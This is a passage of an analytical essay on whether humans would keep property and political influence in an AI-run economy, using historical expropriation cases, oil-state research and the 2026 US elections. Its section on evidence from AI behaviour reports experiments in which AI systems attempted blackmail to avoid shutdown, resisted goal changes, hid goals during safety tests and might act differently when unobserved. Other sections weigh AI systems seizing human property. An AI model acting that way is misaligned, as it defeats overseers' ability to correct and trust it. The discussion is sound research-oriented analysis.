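Assadi works for Mechanize, the company whose founders wrote *Life after work*. In *The case for AI property rights*, he also argues that AI systems should own property, but he thinks they would leave people's property alone even if people did nothing useful. He reasons that an AI system that helped to rob people would have to worry about being robbed next. Others would share this worry and invest less, which would leave everyone with less to buy.

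Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because seizing the wealth would damage confidence in property everywhere else.

The arithmetic supports him in this case. Dividing Alaska's wealth equally among all other Americans would give each of them about $3,000, once. That is well under 1% of what American households own, so taking it would be a bad bargain if it even slightly increased their risk of losing their own property. But Alaskans are also productive, and they are fellow citizens in a country where anyone might move to Alaska, so the example can't show that fear of a precedent would be enough to protect their property without these other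 reasons.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Assadi describes a future with three grades of AI, called A, B and C in order of increasing capability. People are less capable than all of them and no longer do useful work. Suppose the B and C systems propose to take everything people own. The A systems still have jobs, but they expect better AI systems to replace them eventually, and they will then have to live on their savings, as people do. They should therefore oppose a rule that allows robbing anyone who is no longer useful. The B systems can expect to be replaced later, so they should oppose it too.

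How strong this fear has to be depends on how much people own. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. Seizing that 1% would be a mistake for the AI systems if it raised the risk of somebody later taking everything from them by more than 1 percentage point. If people owned 20%, the risk would have to rise by more than 20 points. A small human share may therefore be safer than a large one, as in the war example, because there is less to gain by taking it.

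However, the calculation treats AI systems as a single owner. An individual system that owned 0.01% of all wealth and seized people's 1% would become about a hundred times richer, while the loss of confidence would hurt every owner. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggests that each system might have a 0.5% chance of starting to expropriate people, and that others might follow once one had begun. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one starts would be 63%. Assadi replies that the other systems might stop the first one to protect their own property.

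### Where AI systems might draw the line

Filan doubts that the A systems would see themselves in people's position. AI systems that still do some useful work could agree to protect one another and exclude everyone who does none. Assadi's answer depends on the A systems expecting to become useless later, and they would have less reason to fear this if their owners or makers could keep upgrading them. Filan thinks upgrading AI systems would be easier than upgrading human brains because engineers can design the systems with upgrades in mind. Assadi replies that people might be upgraded too, perhaps as software copies of their brains.

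AI progress might also stop, leaving the best systems with no successors to fear. Filan and Assadi discuss a case where such systems make up 60% of the workforce and less capable ones the other 40%. Assadi argues that if the best systems robbed people, the 40% would be frightened and might strike or demand higher wages. Filan points out that the best systems could respond by taking over the others' computers to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker systems could threaten to destroy those computers, and that small, cheap AI systems may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work. But this last point weakens his main argument, because systems that were always needed would have little reason to defend those who produce nothing.

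AI systems might also be so good at coordinating that they could rob people without endangering their own property. Assadi doubts this, because bargaining often fails even between perfectly rational parties. Each side may hide its strengths or be unable to convince the other that it will keep a deal. Two AI systems could try to solve this by building a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might secretly give it a weakness. He also points out that Amazon coordinates far better than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet does not take the seller's stock.

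The state enforces the same law against Amazon and the ice cream seller, but AI systems might have a separate arrangement. The forum post *on owning galaxies* accepts that they could find it useful to recognise one another's property, but argues that they have no reason to include people. People ignore the territory a dog marks out, and this has never made them worry about their own houses. Filan makes a similar point about pigs. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anybody's rights either, and that few people have yet considered that more capable beings might copy how humans treat animals.

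American history also suggests that property can stay secure for one group for a long time while another group is denied the same protection. The United States took most of its territory from Indigenous nations and let people own slaves, while property became very secure for white citizens. Those who took the land apparently did not expect to lose their own property next. Fear of setting a precedent protects people only if AI systems think that whatever distinguishes people from AI systems could one day be used against AI systems too.

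Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, because that system wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. His personal guess is a 5–10% chance of a rapid burst of self-improvement. He told AXRP that he would also guess roughly a 5–10% risk of something like human extinction or enslavement if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

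### Taxpayers and pensioners

Patel, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Trammell, expects AI systems to support people for much the same reason that workers support pensioners. By his estimate, Americans with six-figure salaries pay about a fifth of their income to support the old. Few would give strangers that much voluntarily, but they comply because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. They might leave if the tax rate were 99%. He therefore wants AI systems to have a stake in the legal system and to find its laws tolerable.

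Patel also thinks people start from a strong position, since they own the chips, factories and power supplies that the first advanced AI systems will need. An AI system that accepts human law can rent these things and grow faster than one that tries to build everything itself. This advantage would shrink as AI systems acquired their own factories.

Pensioners also have protections that people supported by AI systems might lack. Most workers hope to retire one day, many of them love their parents, and pensioners vote. AI systems might care about none of this, although the A systems in Assadi's example would at least expect to retire. But supporting people could become very cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold and payments to people grew tenfold, a 20% tax that funded those payments could fall to 0.2%. Even AI systems that cared nothing for people might prefer paying 0.2% to starting a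 conflict.

### Whether today's ownership would still count

*on owning galaxies* disputes the assumption that present-day shares will matter after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It argues that property depends on somebody powerful enough to enforce it, and that superintelligence would overturn the existing balance of power. If an AI system controlled a company, the directors' legal right to remove it would hardly be enough to let them do so. A benevolent AI system might not preserve today's distribution of wealth either, since it would have no obvious reason to favour whoever owned shares at the time.

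A reply to the post argues that existing institutions could survive, as one possibility among several. Companies currently try to train AI systems to follow written rules, such as serving users well and obeying the law. If that training worked on superintelligent systems, they might advise existing governments and firms instead of replacing them, and money could keep its value because nobody had the time or power to change the whole system. Others in the discussion doubt that the training would work on such systems.

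Thezvi also doubts that property law would survive, and points out that the wealth tax Trammell and Patel call for is itself a mild breach of private property. Societies often protect property in general while taking a good deal of it from particular people.

### War communism in Russia

Assadi's main historical evidence is the Bolshevik policy of war communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the new government nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants by force and banned private trade. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60% of their inhabitants.

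Some of this collapse would have happened anyway, because Russia had just fought the First World War and was in the middle of a civil war. But the policy clearly made it worse, because peasants who expected soldiers to take their surplus had little reason to grow one. After the harvest failed in 1921, a famine killed about 5 million people.

The recovery supports Assadi's argument less well. In 1921 the Soviet government replaced the grain seizures with a tax and let peasants sell the rest of their grain. Farming and industry were roughly back to their pre-war levels by the later 1920s, although the former landlords and factory owners got nothing back. The economy needed secure property rights for people who were producing things, but not for those who had only owned land or factories. In a fully automated economy, people would be in the landlords' position because they would own property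 without producing anything.

The Soviet constitution of 1918 declared that those who did not work should not eat, and took the vote from people who lived on rents or interest. AXRP's guest sees that slogan as a warning to any AI system that hopes to retire. Later events partly support him. From 1929 the government forced peasants into collective farms, so those it had let keep their land in 1921 lost it within about a decade, even though they were still producing food.

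### Tasmania and the Cherokee

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conqueror's interest. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. By 1830 there were about 24,000 colonists, who wanted the Aboriginal hunting grounds as sheep pasture. They had convicts to do the work, so they did not need Aboriginal labour. The fighting killed more than 200 colonists and many more Aboriginal people. The government shipped about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Only 47 were left when the government moved them back to the main island in 1847.

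Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, contrary to what Assadi said on AXRP. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on nearby islands, and about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census.

Assadi also thinks negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no government, but negotiation ended the war. In 1830 the colony sent about 2,200 men across the island in a line, at a cost of about £30,000, and captured two people. George Augustus Robinson, the government's conciliator, then persuaded most of the survivors to leave peacefully. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. The Tasmanians could communicate and make a deal, but no court would enforce it.

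The Cherokee lost their land even though they had access to a court. Thomas Jefferson encouraged Indigenous nations to take up modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest. Many Cherokee became farmers, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government expelled them anyway in 1838, after white settlers had moved in and found gold. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of roughly 16,000 people died as a result.

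Assadi calls this irrational, because other nations learned not to trust American treaties and later wars were more costly. That may be true for the country as a whole, but the settlers who took the farms and gold suffered very little from either, so they had no reason to hold back.

### India's princes

The rulers of India's princely states kept their property for much longer, although the British could have defeated any of them. The British annexed several states in the 1840s and 1850s, which helped provoke the rebellion of 1857. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and more than 500 of them went on ruling about two-fifths of India until independence in 1947. Assadi notes that some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948.

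India's princes were useful to the British because they kept order and collected taxes in places that would have been expensive to govern directly. Independent India had less use for them. It absorbed their states and promised them pensions in its constitution. In 1971, little more than twenty years later, parliament amended the constitution and abolished the pensions.

Being economically useful does not always protect people's property. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent even though the country depended on them for trade. The Inquisition kept what it confiscated and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, but the country bore that loss rather than the Inquisition.

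| Owners | Did the stronger side need them? | Could they enforce their rights? | Cost of seizure to those who decided | What they held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian landlords | No | No, the revolution abolished them | Civil war | Estates | Lost everything |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No | No | High for a small colony | Pasture | Lost almost all their land |
| Cherokee | Hardly | Only on paper | Low for settlers | Farmland and gold | Lost their homeland |
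| Portuguese merchants | Yes | Not against the Inquisition | Low for the Inquisition | Money and goods | Many lost everything |
| Indian princes, 1858–1947 | Yes | Through treaties the British chose to keep | Risk of another rebellion | Land and tax revenue | Mostly kept it |

The five cases suggest that a law protects weak owners only as long as somebody powerful has a reason to enforce it, though five cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when some were chosen because they ended badly. Mutual dependence and the risk of a damaging fight can each provide that reason, but only if the people who decide whether to seize the property would bear the loss. Valuable property puts its owners at greater risk, as gold did in Georgia. People in an automated economy might own very little compared with AI systems, which would help protect them, but what they owned might include land and energy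 that AI systems badly wanted.

### Losing property a little at a time

The government or a rival can also take part of what somebody owns, through taxes, inflation, fraud or a change in the rules. An owner with no other income falls below the floor after losing everything, but a partial loss has that effect only if the owner has little to spare. Suppose, as before, that necessities cost $30,000 a year and capital earns 5% after inflation.

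| | Annual income from $700,000 | Annual income from $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Secure property | $35,000 | $500,000 |
| Wealth tax of 2% a year | $21,000 | $300,000 |
| One-off seizure of half | $17,500 | $250,000 |
| Seizure of everything | $0 | $0 |

With the tax, the smaller owner has to sell some of her capital every year and runs out after about 41 years. She ends up destitute if the government spends the revenue on data centres, but if it uses the revenue to pay everyone an income, the same tax could keep her above the floor, along with people who never owned anything.

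Inflation mainly hurts people who hold simple savings like cash, bonds or fixed pensions. After ten years of 10% inflation, a pension of $30,000 buys what about $11,600 buys today. Owners of land and shares usually lose much less.

People could also give up their property voluntarily. *on owning galaxies* warns that an advanced AI system could find some legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. If each owner had a 2% chance every year of being talked out of everything, about 64% would have lost their property within fifty years. Courts can cancel a contract based on fraud, but a judge might struggle to recognise fraud by a much cleverer system.

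Changes in the rules may be the most dangerous, because they need not mention people. In the earlier example of AI systems bidding for land, rents rose 23-fold in ten years. Suppose a family lives on a plot that would initially rent for $1,000 a year, and pays a land tax of 20% of the rent. Its tax bill would rise from $200 to $4,600, and a family with no other income would have to sell. It would get a high price, but everything else that uses land would also be expensive. AI systems would pay the same tax, but could easily afford it if they used their land more productively.

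Assadi's argument offers less protection here. An AI system that would be alarmed by a law confiscating all human property might see no threat in a land tax on everybody. He accepts that partial expropriation can be rational and gives Jefferson's plan as an example, though he does not call it just. The Cherokee could have lived on a tenth of their land only if they got the tools and training to farm it intensively. Similarly, people could lose 90% of a vast fortune and live well on the rest if they kept enough of what they need.

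### Evidence from AI behaviour

Experiments could test parts of this dispute, and there is already some evidence that AI systems break rules to protect their goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Salib and Goldstein cite others in which systems resisted attempts to change their goals, or hid goals during safety tests.

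Both sides can explain these results. Someone who distrusts AI systems will say that a system willing to blackmail people would also be willing to rob them. Salib and Goldstein would reply that these systems had no legal way to protect themselves and nothing to lose by breaking the rules. A more informative experiment would give some systems savings that they could spend on their goals but would lose if caught cheating. The results would support the case for AI property rights if these systems cheated much less than systems without savings, and count against it if they cheated just as much.

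Researchers could test whether the fear of being next protects the savings of retired owners. They could simulate an economy with several grades of AI, where better systems regularly replace older ones, and have the working systems vote on whether to confiscate the savings of retired ones. If Assadi is right, the voters would oppose confiscation when they expected to retire themselves, and would be more willing to support it when they expected to be upgraded. The researchers could then replace some of the retired systems with people to see whether the voters protected both groups equally.

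The result would hardly apply to systems that don't care about the future. Assadi told AXRP that it made no sense to give property rights to models such as Claude Opus 4.5, because the argument applies to systems whose desires persist from one situation to another. It would therefore help to know whether an AI system makes sacrifices now for something it can have only much later, and whether it counts its copies or successors as itself. A system that regarded its replacement as a continuation of itself might not fear obsolescence.

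Penalties also work only on something a court can identify. An AI system can copy itself, merge with others or disappear, so a fine might fall on the wrong one. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that people own but AI systems run, each with its own assets and a secure digital certificate to authorise its actions. The AI systems in charge would need the company's computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have something to lose if the company broke the law. Regulators could try this on a small scale and see whether fines change what the AI systems do.

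Good behaviour in such tests would be weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Today's AI systems may respect property because companies train them to, and companies might train future systems differently. A system may also behave well when a situation looks like a test, but differently when it could actually take something without consequences.

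## Political leverage: when lost income becomes lost influence

In a democracy, owners with little power rely on the government to enforce their rights, and that government has to win elections. People who lost their wages to AI would depend on the government even more than they do now, for benefits and for the protection of whatever they owned. How they fared could therefore depend on whether the government kept serving them once it no longer needed their work and taxes.

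### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence the state explicitly when they vote, protest or go to court. People also influence it implicitly, because it can't function unless they work, pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. A government that neglects them ends up with a weaker economy and army than its rivals.

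Citizens' implicit influence helped create their explicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they relied on them. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police and has to worry about an uprising.

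AI could remove these needs one by one. Taxes on work are the largest source of revenue for most governments. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from them:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a government can raise up to 46% of GDP by taxing work when labour's share is 60%, but less than 6% when labour's share is 6%. It could replace the lost revenue by taxing AI companies, but it would then have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy and educated, and more reason to care what AI companies wanted.

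Human soldiers and police officers limit a government because they can overthrow it if it mistreats them or their families, and can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that obeyed every order would do neither. AI surveillance might also let a government break up protests before they grew large enough to matter.

Governments could have good reasons for making these changes. A country that kept people in charge of its defence might fall behind one that used AI instead. AI officials could work around the clock and wouldn't take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that citizens might enjoy less crime and better public services, even as laws became too complicated to understand without AI help.

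If a government no longer needed people's work, taxes or military service, its support for them would depend on their votes and on the widely shared belief that a government should look after its people. Companies that earned their money from AI could try to influence both. They could pay for election campaigns and lobbyists, and their products might supply much of the news and conversation that shapes people's beliefs.

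People lose their influence in this way only if the state stops needing them for anything important, elections stop constraining the state, and voters fail to prevent these changes while they still can. A country can avoid this outcome by, for example, keeping its police and courts in human hands, or strictly limiting political spending while most voters still have incomes of their own.

### How economy, state and culture weaken one another

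Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm as easily as good. The state might correct problems in the economy, and public opinion might correct problems in the state, but an industry can also influence both. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking.

In that example, the checks did eventually work. The share of American adults who smoke fell from more than 40% in the mid-1960s to little more than a tenth today, after doctors, courts and governments turned against the industry. But this took half a century, and people did all the correcting. Correction might be harder if officials, journalists and researchers relied on AI systems made by the industry they were meant to control.

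Using one system to repair another can also create new risks, which Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden." If AI takes most jobs and the government responds by paying everyone an income, that solves the immediate problem. But people who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money, just as it is losing its other reasons to serve them.

Culture has had a similar safeguard until now, because ideas needed people to spread them. An ideology could do enormous harm, but one that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. AI systems could create ideas and pass them on among themselves, so an ideology might survive even if it did great harm to people. AI systems could also test which messages people find hardest to resist, much faster than societies could learn to be wary of those messages.

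People could lose cultural influence without producing less culture, so measuring their output would not reveal the loss. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence on the countries around them even though digital media have strengthened ties between tribes and helped artists reach more people. Similarly, people might write more novels and songs than before while AI systems produced most of what shaped public opinion.

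The comparison with indigenous peoples is better at illustrating where people might end up than how they would get there. Indigenous peoples became marginal largely through disease, conquest and forced removal, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no violence and that many people would welcome at every step. Somebody who prefers an AI companion or a cheaper AI lawyer is not trying to weaken anyone's influence.

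### The intelligence curse

In 2025 a closely related argument became known as the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with poor citizens and bad governments. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on income from such resources a rentier state. It can fund itself by selling oil, so it has less need for a productive population.

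Proponents of the intelligence curse theory think advanced AI will resemble oil more than the steam engine. It takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and governments control it, and it could bring in money without most people's help. A government that had no use for educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers for their children. This curse could also be stronger than the one from oil, because oil states still need people as officials and guards, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

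The analogy to oil states assumes that somebody controls AI the way a government controls an oil field. If AI systems pursued their own goals, people might lose influence in a different way. The comparison is still useful because researchers have studied oil states for decades.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) summarises the usual explanation for why oil hinders democracy. In this explanation, oil gives a government a large income that doesn't come from taxes. The ruler then keeps taxes low and public spending high, which weakens demands for democracy. Finally, the government spends heavily to keep the armed forces loyal, and they silence those who still object.

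Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this explanation. They pointed out that simply comparing oil states with other countries could mislead, because the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to oil. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800. They found no link between greater reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and in many of their calculations resources appeared to help democracy.

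*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until about 1970 a few international companies collected most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or negotiated better contracts. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers.

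Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo's observation that most of 53 resource-reliant countries had become more democratic over time. Other countries had made much more progress, so oil could have slowed democratisation without stopping it. Lall later used a statistical method for filling in missing data and supported Andersen and Ross's account of the change in the 1970s. Researchers still disagree about how robust the post-1980 result is, but the timing fits the theory well.

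If this account is right, oil weakened democracy only once governments were collecting the money. The same might be true of AI. A government that let AI companies keep nearly all their profits would still need other taxpayers, though the companies could become powerful enough to cause a different problem.

The effect also depends on the kind of government a country already has. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Greater dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. They suggest that citizens of countries such as Norway, Canada and the United Kingdom could monitor and punish their leaders before the oil money arrived.

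Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, when it discovered oil in the 1960s. It put much of the oil income into a public fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. This is good evidence that strong institutions can withstand large oil revenues. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and the country still needs its people to work, pay tax and serve in the army. Norway's experience therefore can't show whether democracy would survive if a government no longer needed its people for any of this.

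### Votes, welfare states and early guarantees

The simplest reply is that voting rights don't depend on what a person produces. A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and people who lost their jobs to AI would keep their votes and be a very large majority. The results of Wiens and colleagues support this, since democracies with oil did not generally stop holding meaningful elections.

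Kulveit and colleagues worry more that elections will cease to matter than that governments will abolish them. Ministers might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, while voters rely on similar systems to judge the results. A majority could still vote the government out, but the next one might use the same AI systems. Voting also doesn't help people who live in dictatorships, where governments would have even less reason than now to introduce elections.

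Public social spending in rich countries has also risen, from almost nothing in 1900 to around a fifth of GDP, and much of it supports people too old to work. Patel drew on this when he compared people in an AI economy to pensioners. But this spending grew while governments needed healthy workers and loyal soldiers, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much was due to that need and how much to voters' demands or compassion.

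Two oil-rich dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, are more informative, because neither depended much on its people's work. Their records suggest that a government can look after people it hardly needs, but may choose not to. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

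One explanation for the difference is that rulers share their wealth when they fear a revolt. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. If this explanation is right, AI could remove a reason to share by making revolts hopeless, even in countries whose rulers have shared their wealth so far.

A more ambitious reply is that people can secure a claim on AI's income while they still have leverage, which they could do through a public fund like Norway's. The earlier example of people living on capital assumed a 5% return and necessities costing $30,000 a year. At that return, a fund with $300,000 per person would pay each person $15,000 a year, half the cost of necessities. But a government that controls such a fund can raid it or withhold payments from its critics. Putting the shares in people's own accounts would weaken the government's power over them, although some people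 would sell their shares or lose them to fraud.

A constitution could also guarantee everyone an income. India's parliament abolished the princes' constitutional pensions, but a few hundred princes were easy to outvote. A guarantee for everyone should be safer because people without jobs would be most of the electorate. It would still rely on courts and officials to enforce it against a government that wanted to stop paying.

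The third option is to tax AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the sale of AI services. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies already bill customers by the token. The companies that supply the computing power would check the number of tokens sold. If they couldn't verify the number from outside the system, they would apply an average rate for that type of model or, as a last resort, inspect the system itself. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

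Such a tax would raise little at first. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). At that pace, a 10% tax on all its sales would raise about $3.3 billion a year, or less than $10 for each American. The actual proposal would raise less, because it exempts sales to businesses that use AI to make something else. But if AI sales grew a thousandfold, a 10% tax on all of them could pay every American nearly $10,000 a year.

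Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce the tax while they still have an incentive to. This seems sensible, since a small tax is easier to pass than a large one and would let officials learn how to enforce it. Nobody has yet worked out, for example, how to tax people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Competition between countries is another difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries restrict AI to protect their citizens' influence and others don't, the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have the least say.

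### The American elections of 2026

The US midterm elections in November 2026 tested how much AI money could achieve while most people still had jobs. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups, supported light regulation and a federal law that would override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had received $40 million from Anthropic.

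Leading the Future did badly that November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that the industry's groups did poorly while pro-safety groups won big, and expects members of Congress to fear the industry less as a result.

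Unspent campaign money can still influence politicians who fear it will be used against them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress came from its groups' reputation for winning. The groups had earned that reputation partly by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. In 2026 the largest group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry also spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

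By Gage's figures, pro-safety groups outspent the industry's groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, and much of the pro-safety money came from an AI company. The election results therefore don't show that voters defeated AI money by themselves. Voters benefited from a disagreement within the industry, which might not last.

It was also a good year for Democrats, who gained more than 40 seats in the House. Public First supported candidates from both parties, but the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI spending. In a Democratic primary in New York that June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, and he lost.

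Polls give very different impressions of how much voters cared about AI and data centres. Hashim and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% named either as their most important issue when asked an open-ended question. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both can be true, because someone who votes mainly on the cost of living may still dislike a nearby data centre.

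Votes on data centres are better evidence of popular influence, because voters were deciding on a policy rather than choosing between parties. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. These voters could block something AI companies wanted, even though the companies were much richer.

People still earned about half of national income and did nearly all the work, and some of their political money came from wages. Guardrails Alliance, a group funded partly by AI companies' employees and teachers' unions, opposed five candidates in the general election, all of whom lost. If wages disappeared, union dues and the threat of a strike would disappear too.

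The industry also spent very little compared with what it could afford. The $27.9 million was less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue for half a year. An industry that earned most of the country's income could spend thousands of times as much, although Brown's victory suggests that even very large sums don't always work. The election shows that people can still defend their interests when they have both votes and incomes, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could do with votes alone.

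### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want economists to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. If a law firm replaces a lawyer with an AI system now, the lawyer's pay disappears from labour income, and the statistics count the AI company's profit as income from capital, just like the profit on a warehouse.

No official figure for AI's share seems to exist. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, if they continued at the same rate for a year, would equal about 0.1% of American GDP. This is a very rough guide because Anthropic is only one company, sells to customers abroad and buys a lot of what it needs from others. Irwin and colleagues cite a White House report that AI investment raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025, but that figure measures spending on things like data centres, not how much work AI was doing.

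Even a precise figure would measure how much AI does, not how much influence people have. AI systems could do 90% of a country's work while voters and human owners still made every important decision, or they could do 10% of it and decide who got a job, a loan or a prison sentence.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest several other measures. For the economy, they would track how many major business decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. For politics, they would track the complexity of laws and the use of AI in courts, policing and policy. For culture, they would track the human-made share of the most widely consumed material. Most of this would require new data, and some of it would be hard to interpret, since laws, for example, were complicated long before AI.

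Data already exist on where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Saudi Arabia, oil supplies about 75%. The theory of the intelligence curse implies that citizens of a democracy should worry if it begins to depend on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. But a successful tax on AI would also raise the share of revenue that comes from AI companies, so a high share wouldn't show whether those companies had captured the government or the government was taxing them to support its people.

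### When the loss would become irreversible

People who have lost their wages can still vote for a government that will support them. If elections stop working, they can strike, refuse to pay taxes or refuse to obey orders, as long as somebody needs their cooperation. The most plausible point of no return therefore comes when a government, or whoever controls its AI systems, can raise money, keep order and fight wars without the cooperation of any large group of people. Fully automating the economy would not be enough to reach that point if people still staffed the army and the police.

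Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have committed terrible abuses, but those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people. That limit would no longer apply if governments could rely on AI instead. The researchers expect people's loss of influence to become effectively irreversible at some point, but they don't say where that point lies, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss.

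Oil states offer some evidence that people can regain influence. Andersen and colleagues studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. Some of this reflected a wider trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen about 9 points out of 100 more than that trend. Government revenue fell, protests became more common and elections became more competitive. But these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

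People in these countries regained influence as the oil money declined. Income from AI might never decline in the same way, so people could not count on their government needing them again. The oil states also had human soldiers throughout, so they never crossed the threshold described above.

Estimates of the danger vary widely, and there is very little evidence for choosing between them. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He thinks the last survivors would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. No historical data could support such a precise forecast, because no state has ever functioned without people.

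People may also be able to regain influence in ways that have never been tried. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. An automated police force could be harder to abuse than a human one if it reliably refused unlawful orders. The AI systems would have to put the constitution above the orders of the current government, and a government would have to be willing to buy them.

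## Whether the things people value survive competition for resources

People could keep their votes and property, own AI systems that served them faithfully, and still lose much of what they care about if their values put them at a disadvantage against rivals who didn't share them. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates this worry from the worry about jobs.

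Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the things people value. Suppose parents hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Similarly, AI systems could protect people and earn money for them to spend as they liked. Carlsmith thinks human workers will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, but he doesn't think this means human values will lose too.

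The separation doesn't work for everything. Someone who loves teaching values the labour itself, so an AI system that teaches in her place doesn't give her what she wants. She would need enough income from elsewhere to teach for pleasure, as American households that farm at a loss do to keep farming.

People also have to get AI systems to pursue their aims. This may be harder for some aims than for others, since it is easier to count clicks on a website than to measure whether the website benefits anyone. Carlsmith sets this problem aside and asks whether good values would still be a handicap if they were as easy to give an AI system as any other values.

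### What competition might strip away

A firm in a fiercely competitive industry might give its staff only as much holiday as they need to stay productive. The fear is that leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and even consciousness also use resources that could go towards competing, and that those who do without them will win.

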